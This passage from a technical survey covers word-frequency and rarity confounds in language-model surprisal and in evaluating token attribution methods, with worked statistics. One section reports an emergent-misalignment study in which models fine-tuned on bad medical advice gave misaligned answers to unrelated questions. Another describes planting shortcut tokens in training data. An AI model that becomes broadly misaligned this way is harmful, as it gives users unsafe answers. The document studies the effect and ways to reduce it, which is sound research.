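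This conclusion depends partly on the choice to credit frequency with everything it shares with surprisal. When Opedal and colleagues credited the shared part to surprisal instead, frequency still explained more than surprisal in most languages, which makes their conclusion considerably stronger. Their conclusion doesn't contradict Shain's results, since an effect can be small and still improve predictions.

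### Larger models predict rare words better

Surprisal also depends on the language model used to compute it. Beyond a certain size, larger models' surprisal predicts reading times less well, even though the models are better at predicting text. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) found the same pattern in models whose training data had almost no overlap with the test texts, which suggests that leaked test texts are not the cause.

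Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) traced the problem to rare words in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*. They computed surprisal with four families of models and used it to predict reading times for four collections of English texts. They sorted the words into five groups by frequency. Model size made the most difference among the rarest fifth of words, which larger models predicted much more accurately than smaller ones. People still read these words slowly, so the larger models' low surprisal made the predicted reading times too short.

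Pythia models saved at different stages of training show how the difference develops. The models first learned to predict frequent words. Up to about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, models of different sizes had similar surprisal. From step 2,000, the larger models improved faster on rare words.

Oh and colleagues then limited the context to the most recent 49, 24 or 9 tokens, which is a form of occlusion. The surprisal of rare words rose more in larger models, so these models rely more on distant context to predict them. The predicted word's frequency can therefore influence attribution scores too. If a score measures a change in the next word's log probability, distant inputs may score higher when that word is rare. An auditor who combines scores from many predictions should control for the frequency of both the input word and the predicted word.

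The same reading data can also show a small or large effect of frequency beyond surprisal, depending on which model the surprisal comes from. Oh and Schuler's *Word Frequency Modulates the Effects of Model Size and Training Data Amount* predicted reading times from frequency together with surprisal from Pythia models of four sizes at five stages of training. Frequency added more to the predictions when the surprisal came from larger models with more training. An auditor who controls attribution scores for surprisal should normally compute the surprisal with the audited model, because a smaller model may assign high surprisal to words that the audited model predicts easily.

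### Contextual diversity and document frequency

Word frequency may not be the best measure of how familiar a word is. *The effects of contextual diversity on lexical processing* describes an influential study by Adelman and colleagues, which found that the number of documents containing a word was a better predictor of how quickly people recognized it than the word's total frequency. Psychologists call this number contextual diversity. It is the same as document frequency, so regressing on its logarithm is equivalent to regressing on IDF with the sign of the coefficient reversed.

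Frequency and diversity differ most for words that cluster in a few texts, such as the characters' names that *The Children and Young People's Books Lexicon (CYP-LEX)* mentions. They also seem to affect the brain differently. *Does narrator variability facilitate incidental word learning in the classroom?* reports that an electrical brain response linked to word meaning is larger for words of low frequency but also for words of high diversity. If diversity were only a better measure of frequency, the response should be larger for words of low diversity.

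Church and Gale show in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)* that words with nearly the same frequency can appear in different numbers of documents. In 85,432 news stories from 1989, "boycott" occurred 1,009 times and "somewhat" 1,013 times, but "boycott" appeared in 676 stories and "somewhat" in 979. A story about a boycott tends to repeat the word, while "somewhat" can appear once in a story on any topic.

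To measure this clustering, Church and Gale calculated the IDF each word would have if its occurrences were scattered at random. For a word that occurs $f$ times in $D$ documents, this is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IDF}} = -\log_2\left(1 - e^{-f/D}\right)$$

The formula predicts an IDF of 6.41 bits for both words if they occur by chance. The actual IDF is 6.45 for "somewhat", almost exactly as predicted, but 6.98 for "boycott". Church and Gale suggest that the gap between actual and predicted IDF identifies good keywords better than IDF itself, which favours very rare words however they are distributed.

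Church and Gale found a correlation of −0.994 between log frequency and IDF across 193 words ranging from very rare to very common, but controlling for one does not necessarily control for the other. Among 53 words that each occurred between 1,000 and 1,020 times, IDF ranged from 6.4 for "noting" to 7.6 for "governors". These differences were not just chance, since they largely persisted in other years, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.80 between 1989 and the four other years.

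Equally frequent words are useful for testing attribution scores. If "boycott" consistently scores higher than the equally frequent "somewhat", word frequency can't be the reason. The model may rely on "boycott" because it reveals the topic, although the two words also differ in part of speech and in how well the context predicts them.

### Partial correlation

Suppose an auditor has three numbers for each word in a set of texts: its attribution score, its rarity and its causal effect, which is the change in the model's output when the auditor replaces the word. The scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the causal effects, but rarity could account for most of this apparent faithfulness. Rarity has a correlation of 0.7 with the scores and 0.6 with the causal effects. If rarity were the only connection between scores and effects, their correlation would be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

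A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related when a third is held fixed. With $s$ for score, $e$ for causal effect and $r$ for rarity, it is

$$\rho_{se \cdot r} = \frac{\rho_{se} - \rho_{sr}\,\rho_{er}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sr}^2)(1-\rho_{er}^2)}} = \frac{0.5 - 0.42}{\sqrt{0.51 \times 0.64}} \approx 0.14$$

Among words of equal rarity, the scores are therefore poor predictors of which words have large effects. With only 100 independent words, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining correlation would run from about −0.06 to 0.33, so the correlation could be zero. With 1,000 words, the interval would run from 0.08 to 0.20.

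The same formula helps to interpret *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026), which compared language models' surprisal with people's ratings of how novel 15,155 metaphorical words were in their sentences. One of the more novel examples is "water" that "shone and danced". Earlier research had found that surprisal from smaller models matches such ratings better, which might suggest that smaller models make more human-like predictions.

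Momen and Zarrieß found a simpler explanation. A word's rarity in general English had a rank correlation of 0.66 with novelty, higher than surprisal from any of the eight Pythia models they tested. The smallest model's surprisal matched the ratings best after only 128 training steps, when it was also closest to rarity. At that point, surprisal had a correlation of 0.95 with the word's rarity in the training data. The table uses rarity in general English, and its last column applies the partial correlation formula to the published figures:

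| Pythia model | Surprisal and novelty | Surprisal and rarity | Surprisal and novelty, rarity held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters, 128 steps | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 70 million parameters, fully trained | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 12 billion parameters, fully trained | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

When rarity is held fixed, the large differences between the models nearly disappear. When surprisal is held fixed instead, rarity still correlates with novelty at 0.55 in the fully trained small model. Momen and Zarrieß rightly warn against treating the best match with human ratings as evidence about prediction in context. An attribution method that matches human judgments unusually well needs the same check.

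### Other ways to control for rarity

Correlating residuals gives the same result as a partial correlation. The auditor predicts the scores from rarity with a linear regression and keeps the errors, called residuals, then does the same for the causal effects. The correlation between the two sets of residuals is again 0.14. Plotting them can show whether a few unusual words account for the whole relation.

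Opedal and colleagues explain that using residuals for only one predictor in a regression can be confusing. In the worked case, regressing score on causal effect and rarity gives standardized coefficients of 0.125 for effect and 0.625 for rarity. If the auditor replaces the causal effects with their residuals, the effect coefficient stays at 0.125 but the rarity coefficient rises to 0.70, even though the rarity values are the same.

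It can be clearer to report how much of the variation in scores each predictor explains. Together, causal effect and rarity explain 50% of it. Rarity alone explains 49% and causal effect alone 25%, so they overlap heavily:

| How to divide the shared 24% | Causal effect | Rarity |
|---|---|---|
| All to rarity | 1% | 49% |
| All to causal effect | 25% | 25% |
| Equally | 13% | 37% |

The last row averages over the orders in which the predictors can enter the regression. Opedal and colleagues used this technique, called LMG, which is the same calculation as a Shapley value with predictors in place of tokens. No statistic can determine which division is correct, because the answer depends on why rarity and causal effect are related.

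The auditor can sort the words into strata of similar rarity and examine each stratum separately. This avoids assuming that the relations are linear, and it shows whether a pattern holds only among common or only among rare words. But rarity still varies within a stratum, especially the rarest one, which may contain both moderately uncommon words and words that occur once in a billion. Narrower strata reduce the problem but leave fewer words in each.

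An auditor might also use matched pairs, comparing each high-scoring word with a low-scoring word of the same frequency, surprisal, length and number of pieces. This comparison is easy to understand, but it covers only words that have a match. The most common words, such as "of", may have none, so the result may not apply to them.

Mixed-effects regression suits data in which the same texts and words occur repeatedly. For token $i$ in text $j$, a simple version is

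$$s_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 e_{ij} + \beta_2 r_{ij} + \beta_3 \ell_{ij} + \beta_4 p_{ij} + u_j + v_{w} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\ell$ is the word's length, $p$ its position and $\varepsilon$ the remaining error. The term $u_j$ allows all scores in one text to be higher or lower than in another, which avoids the pooling problem in the studies of BERT. The term $v_w$ does the same for each distinct word $w$, so that 500 occurrences of "the" don't count as 500 independent pieces of evidence about common words. Oh and Schuler also allowed the effect of surprisal to differ between readers, and an auditor can likewise allow $\beta_1$ to differ between texts.

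A regression cannot separate the effects of two predictors that are almost identical. For this reason, *Lexical Frequency and Sentence Context Influence the Brain's Response to Single Words* did not interpret its individual coefficients. In the data from 11 languages, frequency and surprisal have a correlation of 0.57, which makes the uncertainty of each coefficient about 1.2 times what it would be if the predictors were unrelated. In the early Pythia model, the correlation is 0.95 and the factor is 3.2.

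An inaccurate measure of rarity is harder to notice. Suppose rarity has a correlation of 0.8 with the scores and 0.6 with the causal effects, and fully explains the relation between them. The scores and effects then have a correlation of 0.48, and the true partial correlation is zero. If the auditor estimates rarity from a different kind of text and the estimate has a correlation of only 0.9 with the true value, the observed correlations with rarity fall to 0.72 and 0.54, and the partial correlation rises to 0.16. This is more than the 0.14 in the worked case, so a small positive result could be due to an imprecise control. Where the training data are public, an auditor can count words in them directly.

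### A rarity control on training data

The emergent misalignment study by Masud and Parvez uses these controls, although its scores apply to tokens in the training data, not in a prompt. Each score is the rise in a token's log probability after fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

The scores were very unequal. In Llama, the top 5% of tokens held 32% of the total positive score. The highest-scoring tokens included few medical words and many words that express unwarranted certainty. But scores correlated with surprisal at 0.68, so the overconfident words might have scored high only because the original model assigned them low probability.

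To remove the advantage that improbable tokens have from the start, Masud and Parvez divided the tokens into fifths by their original surprisal. In each fifth, they divided the share of overconfident words among the highest-scoring tokens by their share among all tokens:

| Surprisal in the original model | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.76 | 1.10 |
| Second fifth | 1.03 | 0.78 |
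| Middle fifth | 1.86 | 1.07 |
| Fourth fifth | 2.18 | 1.59 |
| Highest fifth | 2.02 | 1.59 |
| Median | 1.86 | 1.10 |

In Llama, overconfident words were over-represented in each fifth, though only barely in one. Standardizing the scores within tenths left the median almost unchanged at 1.88. Subtracting each answer's average score, which removes changes that affect all its tokens, lowered the median to 1.49.

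For Qwen, Masud and Parvez conclude that rarity largely explains the pattern. The median supports this, and it fell to 0.77 after they subtracted each answer's average. But the ratio was 1.59 in the two fifths with the highest surprisal, where tokens have the most room to gain probability. Some of that may come from differences in surprisal within each fifth, which could be tested by using narrower groups. On this evidence, the pattern is weaker and less consistent in Qwen than in Llama, but it may not be entirely due to rarity.

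Masking the highest-scoring 40% of tokens, so that smaller models could not learn from them, worked in both families. The researchers asked each model eight non-medical questions 100 times and had GPT-4o judge the answers:

| Training | Misaligned answers, Llama | Misaligned answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Without a random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Without the top-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

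One possible explanation is that the models trained without the top-scoring tokens simply learned less. They did predict new bad medical answers less well. In Llama, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 12.5, compared with 6.3 after training on all tokens. But predictions worsened mostly for the kinds of words that the researchers had masked. Compared with random masking, perplexity was 3.7 times as high on overconfident words and only 1.3 times as high on medical words, so the model still seems to have learned much of the medical vocabulary.

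The random mask does not sufficiently control for rarity, because high-scoring tokens tend to have high surprisal and therefore contribute more to the training loss. The comparison still lacks a mask matched on surprisal, which would cover tokens that are just as improbable but have lower scores. If that mask reduced misalignment equally well, the benefit would come from removing improbable tokens, and the scores would add nothing.

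A matching mask may be hard to build at 40%, because many of the most improbable tokens are probably already among the top scorers, leaving too few to use as matches. Masking only the top 5% or 10% would leave more to choose from. The researchers also ran each condition only once, so repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

Masking succeeded in Qwen, but the mask removed every kind of high-scoring token, so this result does not show that overconfident wording caused the misalignment there. The rarity control suggests that overconfident words had little special importance among the removed tokens.

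### When a rarity control removes real reliance

All these methods compare words of similar rarity, which removes the differences between rare and common words. If the model itself gives rarer words more influence, as the MiniLM search model does, this also removes many of the real differences in causal effect, so a faithful score can look much worse after controlling for rarity.

Suppose the causal effects in such a model have a correlation of 0.95 with rarity. An attribution method measures these effects with a little random error, so its scores have a correlation of 0.90 with them. The method adds no preference for rare words, so the scores are related to rarity only through the effects, with a correlation of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Holding rarity fixed gives

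$$\rho_{se \cdot r} = \frac{0.90 - 0.855 \times 0.95}{\sqrt{(1-0.855^2)(1-0.95^2)}} \approx 0.54$$

The correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.54, although nothing is wrong with the scores. If effects depended only on rarity, words of equal rarity would have the same effect, and a partial correlation would be undefined.

Holding the causal effect fixed is a better test for a frequency artifact. It asks whether, among words that matter equally to the output, the rarer ones still get higher scores:

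$$\rho_{sr \cdot e} = \frac{\rho_{sr} - \rho_{se}\,\rho_{er}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{se}^2)(1-\rho_{er}^2)}}$$

For the faithful scores above, the result is 0, because 0.90 × 0.95 accounts for all of their correlation with rarity. In the worked case, it is (0.7 − 0.3) divided by 0.69, or about 0.58. Those scores follow rarity much more closely than the measured causal effects can explain, which suggests an artifact.

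Random error in the measured effects could produce the same result by making the control imprecise. The auditor can check this by measuring each word's effect twice, with different replacement words. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, random error could explain the entire 0.58 only if the two sets of effects correlated at 0.43 or lower. A correlation of 0.8 would mean that most of the relation between scores and rarity has another cause.

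## Testing causal reliance by changing the input

Statistical controls depend on good measurements of each word's causal effect. An auditor gets these measurements by changing the input and running the model again. The auditor can also choose texts in which the words that matter are not rare.

### Crossing rarity with relevance

In most texts, the rare words are also the informative ones. A method that follows rarity and a method that follows the model's reliance will then produce similar scores. To separate them, the auditor needs words from all four combinations of frequency and relevance:

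| | The correct answer depends on the word | The correct answer does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | "not", "only", "if" | "the", "of" |
| Rare | the name of a drug, in a question about that drug | an unrelated surname |

Both kinds of method give "the" a low score and the drug a high one, so we can learn little from those two cells. The two kinds score "not" and the surname differently.

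Here is an invented example. A model reads the note "The patient, Mr Szymborski, is not allergic to penicillin" and answers the question "Does this note rule out a penicillin allergy?" It gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. The auditor then changes one word of the note at a time, replacing "The" with "Our", "not" with "now", "penicillin" with "ibuprofen", and "Szymborski" with another rare surname. The second and third changes should turn the answer into "no". All the numbers in the table are made up, and rarity is the negative log frequency in bits:

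| Word | Rarity | Drop in probability of "yes" | Score from method A | Score from method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 4 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| not | 8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| penicillin | 20 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Szymborski | 23 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Method A fails because its scores follow word frequency more than relevance. It gives the two rare words an average score of 0.65 and the two frequent ones 0.08, but the words that matter average 0.35 and those that don't average 0.38. Method B gives rare and frequent words nearly the same average, 0.40 and 0.41, while the words that matter average 0.78 and those that don't average 0.04. If the auditor had looked only at "The" and "penicillin", both methods would have passed. A doctor using method A's saliency map would see the patient's name in the strongest colour and "not" in one of the weakest.

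A real audit would need many such texts, with different names, drugs and sentence structures, because "not" could also score low for other reasons, such as its position. The auditor also has to measure how much the probability drops when each word is replaced, instead of assuming the drop from the correct answer. If replacing "not" lowered the probability by only 0.03, the model would barely rely on the word. A low score for "not" would then be accurate, and the problem would be the model's failure to use the word.

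Attribution scores can be wrongly high for common words as well as rare ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examined cases in which a model copied the right answer from a text but the answer was missing from the five highest-scoring tokens. Some of these explanations highlighted high-frequency words instead. In the two datasets with longer texts, the explanations highlighted proper nouns or adjectives near the answer in about half of the failures in one dataset and about a third in the other. An auditor who looks only for undeserved scores on rare words would miss the errors on high-frequency words.

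### Replacing a word with a matched one

To change a word while keeping its rarity fixed, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. List possible replacements with the same part of speech, number of pieces and approximate log frequency as the original word.
2. Put each one into the text and use the audited model to compute its surprisal there.
3. Discard replacements that are much more or less surprising than the original.
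4. Run the model with each of the $K$ remaining replacements and average the drop in its output:

$$\Delta_i = f(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_{i \to k})$$

Here $x_{i \to k}$ is the text with replacement $k$ in place of word $i$. Several replacements are better than one because each adds its own meaning. For example, "now" means that the patient has an allergy, while "perhaps" means that the patient might have one.

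Frequency and surprisal are hard to match at the same time. After "Mr Szymborski is", a model might give "not" a probability of 1/8 and "now" 1/64, a difference of three bits in surprisal, even though both words are common. A replacement can also make the words after it more surprising, so the auditor should compare the surprisal of the whole text before and after the change.

If no close match exists, a second measurement can show whether the difference matters. The auditor replaces an irrelevant word, such as the surname, with one that adds three bits of surprisal. If this lowers the output by 0.02, three extra bits are unlikely to explain the 0.90 drop from changing "not".

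The opposite replacement uses a word with a different frequency but the same role. In the invented note, the auditor could replace "Szymborski" with "Smith". If the name's score fell from 0.70 to 0.20 while its measured effect stayed at 0.01, the high score would be a frequency artifact. In a model that uses rarity, such as the MiniLM search model, the effect could change along with the score. Surnames also differ in national origin and often in how many pieces the tokenizer splits them into, so the auditor should try several common and several rare ones.

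### Planting a shortcut

Matched replacement measures what a model has learned. An auditor can also train a model to rely on a particular word and check whether an attribution method finds it. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed a procedure for this. They added 20% more examples to a dataset of texts, such as movie reviews. In the simplest version, each added example contained one of two new tokens. Examples with the first token were always labeled 0 and examples with the second were always labeled 1, regardless of the rest of the text.

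They also planted two-token shortcuts. In one, the label token counts only if a second special token is present. In another, the order of the two tokens determines the label. Earlier research found that real models learn such patterns too. When a review contains a rating like "3 out of 10", sentiment classifiers largely ignore the rest of the review, and no single token in the rating is enough on its own.

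Before scoring anything, the researchers checked that the models used the shortcut. On new texts whose labels followed the planted rule, models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data alone were 50% accurate, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label.

The table gives the precision of several methods for BERT and an older LSTM network on short movie review sentences. Precision is the share of a method's top one or two tokens that were planted.

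| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Gradient norms worked best for BERT, and gradient × input worked best for the LSTM. Using the mask token as the baseline raised the precision of integrated gradients for BERT from about 0.3 to 0.71 in both cases. Taking the mean of the numbers within a token's gradient, instead of their norm, cut the precision for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all datasets and shortcuts. A good result for one model and shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a method will work for another.

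These results also can't rule out a preference for rare words. The planted tokens were new to the vocabulary, so their frequency in ordinary English is zero. A program that ranked tokens by that frequency, without using the model, would have a precision of 1.00 in every column. Ranking by frequency in the training data would give a different result. The added examples make up a sixth of the data, so if the two labels are equally common, each planted token in the simplest version appears in about one text in twelve. Its IDF is then 3.6 bits, lower than that of most content words.

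To test for a frequency artifact, an auditor should plant the shortcut twice, once with a common word and once with a rare one. Bastings and colleagues allow the use of existing words, provided that no text in the data contradicts the rule. For a common word such as "also", this means first removing it from the original texts or replacing it there. Each text should also contain a decoy of the opposite frequency that appears equally often with both labels:

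| Planted shortcut | Decoy | A method that follows rarity ranks first | A faithful method ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | Rare word | the decoy | the shortcut |
| Rare word | Common word | the shortcut | the shortcut |

Both words should be single tokens and occur in the same number of added examples. A new role for "also" may be harder to learn because the model has already learned the word's usual role in pretraining, so the accuracy check has to succeed in both versions. If it does, an attribution method's precision of 0.95 for the rare shortcut and 0.40 for the common one would be strong evidence of a frequency artifact.

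The accuracy check matters because a model may not learn the rule that produced its data. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) created data in which every word adds a fixed amount to the log odds of a label. "Perfect" adds 1.5 each time it occurs. For texts that only repeated "perfect", estimated Shapley values were close to 1.5 in a simple network. In BERT and GPT-2, they were above 1.5 for short texts and below it for long ones. But Shapley values add up to the change in the model's output, so the transformers probably didn't add 1.5 for each repetition, and the scores may have described the models correctly even though they didn't match the data.

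Auditors who can't train a model can plant information in a prompt. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses passages that contradict the answers a model gives without them. If the model answers "Havana" without the passage but "Accra" with a passage that contains that name, a good explanation should highlight "Accra" in the passage.

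In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a password in a long, unrelated text and asked Llama 2 for it. After checking that the answer was correct, they computed the share of the total attribution score that went to the hidden message, the instructions and the question. The unrelated text received more than half of the score even in the shortest prompts, and its share reached over 90% in prompts of 10,000 tokens.

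The hidden message contained made-up words, such as "Hagazin", so a preference for rare words would have helped the methods find it. Yet in one map the researchers show, much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and words like "the" and "of". The totals may overstate the problem for someone who reads only the top of a ranking. If 100 relevant tokens score 0.1 each and 9,900 irrelevant ones score 0.01 each, the irrelevant tokens receive 91% of the total even though every relevant token ranks above them.

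### Explaining one answer against another

A language model's prediction depends on many things, including grammar, topic and tone. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input gives its highest score to "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why the word is "barking".

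Contrastive attribution explains why a model chose one output, the target $t$, over another, the foil $f$. For gradient × input, the score is

$$s_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial (z_t - z_f)}{\partial e_i}$$

where $z_t$ and $z_f$ are the model's raw scores (logits) for the two outputs. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" gets a high score because dogs bark. With "walking" as the foil, the high score goes to "stop", because people more often want to stop barking than walking. The same subtraction works for gradient norms and occlusion.

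In the penicillin example, the auditor would compare "yes" with "no". Suppose that three words contribute the following amounts to the two logits:

| Word | Contribution to "yes" | Contribution to "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| not | 2.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 |
| Szymborski | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The word "Answer" at the end of the prompt contributes most to "yes", but it supports both options equally. Subtracting one option's contributions from the other's cancels it out and leaves "not" at the top.

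This can also remove some effects of frequency, if a rare word raises or lowers all logits by similar amounts. It does not remove the effect of embedding length, because $e_i$ still multiplies the difference. The choice of foil can add a frequency effect. If the target is common and the foil is rare, the scores partly explain why the model prefers common words. The target and foil should therefore have similar frequencies.

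Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". Grammar determines which earlier word should matter, which is "teenagers" in this example. For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores usually ranked this word higher than ordinary scores did, especially when it was far from the predicted word. Ordinary scores did not always do better than random ones.

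Grammar determines which word a model should use, so a high rank for "teenagers" is only indirect evidence of what GPT-2 used. A method could also rank the relevant word high because it is rare, since that word is often a noun, a name or a verb. Cases where a noun has to agree with "this" or "those" are more useful, because these words are common and a method that favors rare words would rank them low.

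In a second test, ten graduate students predicted which of two words GPT-2 had chosen. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. Accuracy was 63.1% with occlusion and 64.6% with its contrastive version. These gains are statistically significant but small.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the idea to mistakes that Qwen3 models made on common benchmarks. In each, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model toward the right answer. They found a clear pair in only 17% to 41% of cases, depending on the benchmark. They then divided the difference between the two tokens' logits among the input tokens.

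In one case, the smallest model preferred a comma to "and" even though the instructions forbade commas. The attribution maps showed the word "commas" in the instructions clearly counting against the comma in a larger model, but not in the small one. A faithful method should show this when a model doesn't use a necessary word. However, Tan and colleagues judged the maps by eye, and a pattern can look like a good explanation without being the cause. Their masking test gives stronger evidence, because masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to reverse the preference for the wrong token.

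### Rewriting the text to change the answer

To avoid the unusual text that deletion and masking can produce, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, evaluate attribution scores by having a second model, the editor, rewrite the high-scoring words:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps with words that fit a different label, such as negative instead of positive.
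3. Run the audited model on the new text.
4. If its answer has not changed, mask another 10% and repeat, up to 50%.

A better attribution method should need fewer masked tokens, since it leads the editor to the words that determine the answer.

The researchers counted an edited text as unusual if its surprisal under the audited model was higher than that of 99% of the original texts. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma with two billion parameters, masking the tokens with the highest gradient norms made 95% of texts unusual. Deleting those tokens made 20% unusual, and the three editors made between 1% and 8% unusual. Deleting tokens chosen by SHAP scores instead made 81% unusual. For a version of Gemma that the researchers had fine-tuned for classification, almost no texts were unusual under any of these changes, probably because fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to style.

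The table gives the average percentage of masked tokens with the smallest editor. Lower is better, and texts whose label never changed count as 50%:

| Method | Fine-tuned, movie reviews | Instruction-tuned, movie reviews | Instruction-tuned, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 42.9 | 45.8 |
| Occlusion | 35.5 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 45.7 |
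| SHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| Random scores | 44.6 | 44.8 | 44.9 |

Gradient norms and occlusion clearly beat random scores on the fine-tuned model. Their lead was much smaller on the instruction-tuned model, and on news topics no method consistently beat random scores. Integrated gradients may have performed poorly partly because the researchers used only five steps and a zero baseline, while Sundararajan and colleagues recommend at least 20 steps.

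The results also depend on the editor. It may change the label by exploiting a quirk of the audited model, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out, or fail to produce a suitable word even when the right token is masked. It may also reverse a review's sentiment more easily by rewriting rare, emotional words, which would favour attribution methods that give rare words high scores. An auditor can check for this by having the editor rewrite the rarest words as well.

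### Metrics that reward keeping more words

Measures of faithfulness, such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, have their own biases. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed inputs. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) warns against using masking tests to compare the explanations of two different models, because masking itself may affect the models differently.

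Soft perturbation was meant to avoid some of the damage done by removing words outright. It treats each attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping the word. A word with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the random copies of the text, and its embedding becomes zero in the rest. A measure called Soft-NS then compares the outputs:

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_{\text{none}} - \Delta_{\text{kept}})}{\Delta_{\text{none}}}$$

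Here $\Delta_{\text{none}}$ is how much the output changes when no words remain, and $\Delta_{\text{kept}}$ is how much it changes when the random selection remains. A value of 1 means the kept words preserve the original output. A related measure, Soft-NC, removes high-scoring words instead and is higher when the output changes more.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these measures favour methods with high average scores. The expected number of kept words is simply the sum of the scores, and a text with more words left in it tends to produce an output closer to the original. These are their results for Llama 3.1 on movie reviews:

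| Method | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing (an occlusion method) | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM (the researchers' own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which also kept far more words than the others.

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power $\alpha$ and choose $\alpha$ so that all methods keep the same share $\pi$ of the $n$ words on average:

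$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, one method might give four words scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, and another might give them 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Both methods rank the words identically, but the first keeps 1.16 words on average and the second keeps 1.8. Squaring the second method's scores makes them equal to the first's, so any difference in Soft-NS disappears. The researchers repeat the comparison for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarize the results with the area under the curve.

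After the correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS in both models tested, Llama and Mistral, and no method clearly led. On the corrected Soft-NC, random scores still beat three methods in one model and two in the other, and Grad-ELLM had the best average in both.

The correction equalizes how many words each method keeps but not how rare they are. One method could keep 20 words that are mostly names and technical terms, while another keeps 20 that are mostly function words. If the rarer words carry more of the text's content, the first method could do better even if its scores don't reflect what the model relies on.

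### Comparing each method with a ranking by rarity

All the evaluations above compared attribution methods with random or equal scores. That standard is too easy, because rare words tend to be informative, so a method can beat random scores just by favouring them. Every method should also have to beat a ranking of words by rarity alone.

*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) already compared attribution scores with IDF weights and equal weights as ways to weight the words of newsgroup posts. Weighting by attribution scores grouped the posts by topic better than either alternative. However, this tested whether the scores were useful for sorting documents. A test of faithfulness should put the rarity ranking through the same procedure as the attribution method.

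Suppose an auditor replaces the top 10% of words in each of 200 texts and measures the average drop in the output:

| Ranking | Average drop | Lead over random | Lead over rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.05 | – | – |
| Rarity | 0.22 | 0.17 | – |
| Method A | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Method B | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Method A clearly outperforms random scores but has almost no lead over rarity. If that lead varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.2, its 95% confidence interval is about −0.01 to 0.05. With the same variation, the interval for method B's lead over rarity is 0.16 to 0.22.

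The auditor should rank words by frequency, IDF and surprisal, and compare the attribution method with whichever ranking does best. For soft perturbation, the rarity scores need the same correction as the attribution scores. For planted shortcuts, the auditor should measure rarity in both general text and the training data, since the two can give opposite results.

A recent result suggests that ranking tokens by rarity could rival attribution scores. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested attribution scores for Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 by replacing the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measuring the drop in the correct word's log probability. Two of their scores, which measure a token's influence on the whole prediction or on the model's confidence without regard to which word is correct, matched or beat scores computed for the correct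 word.

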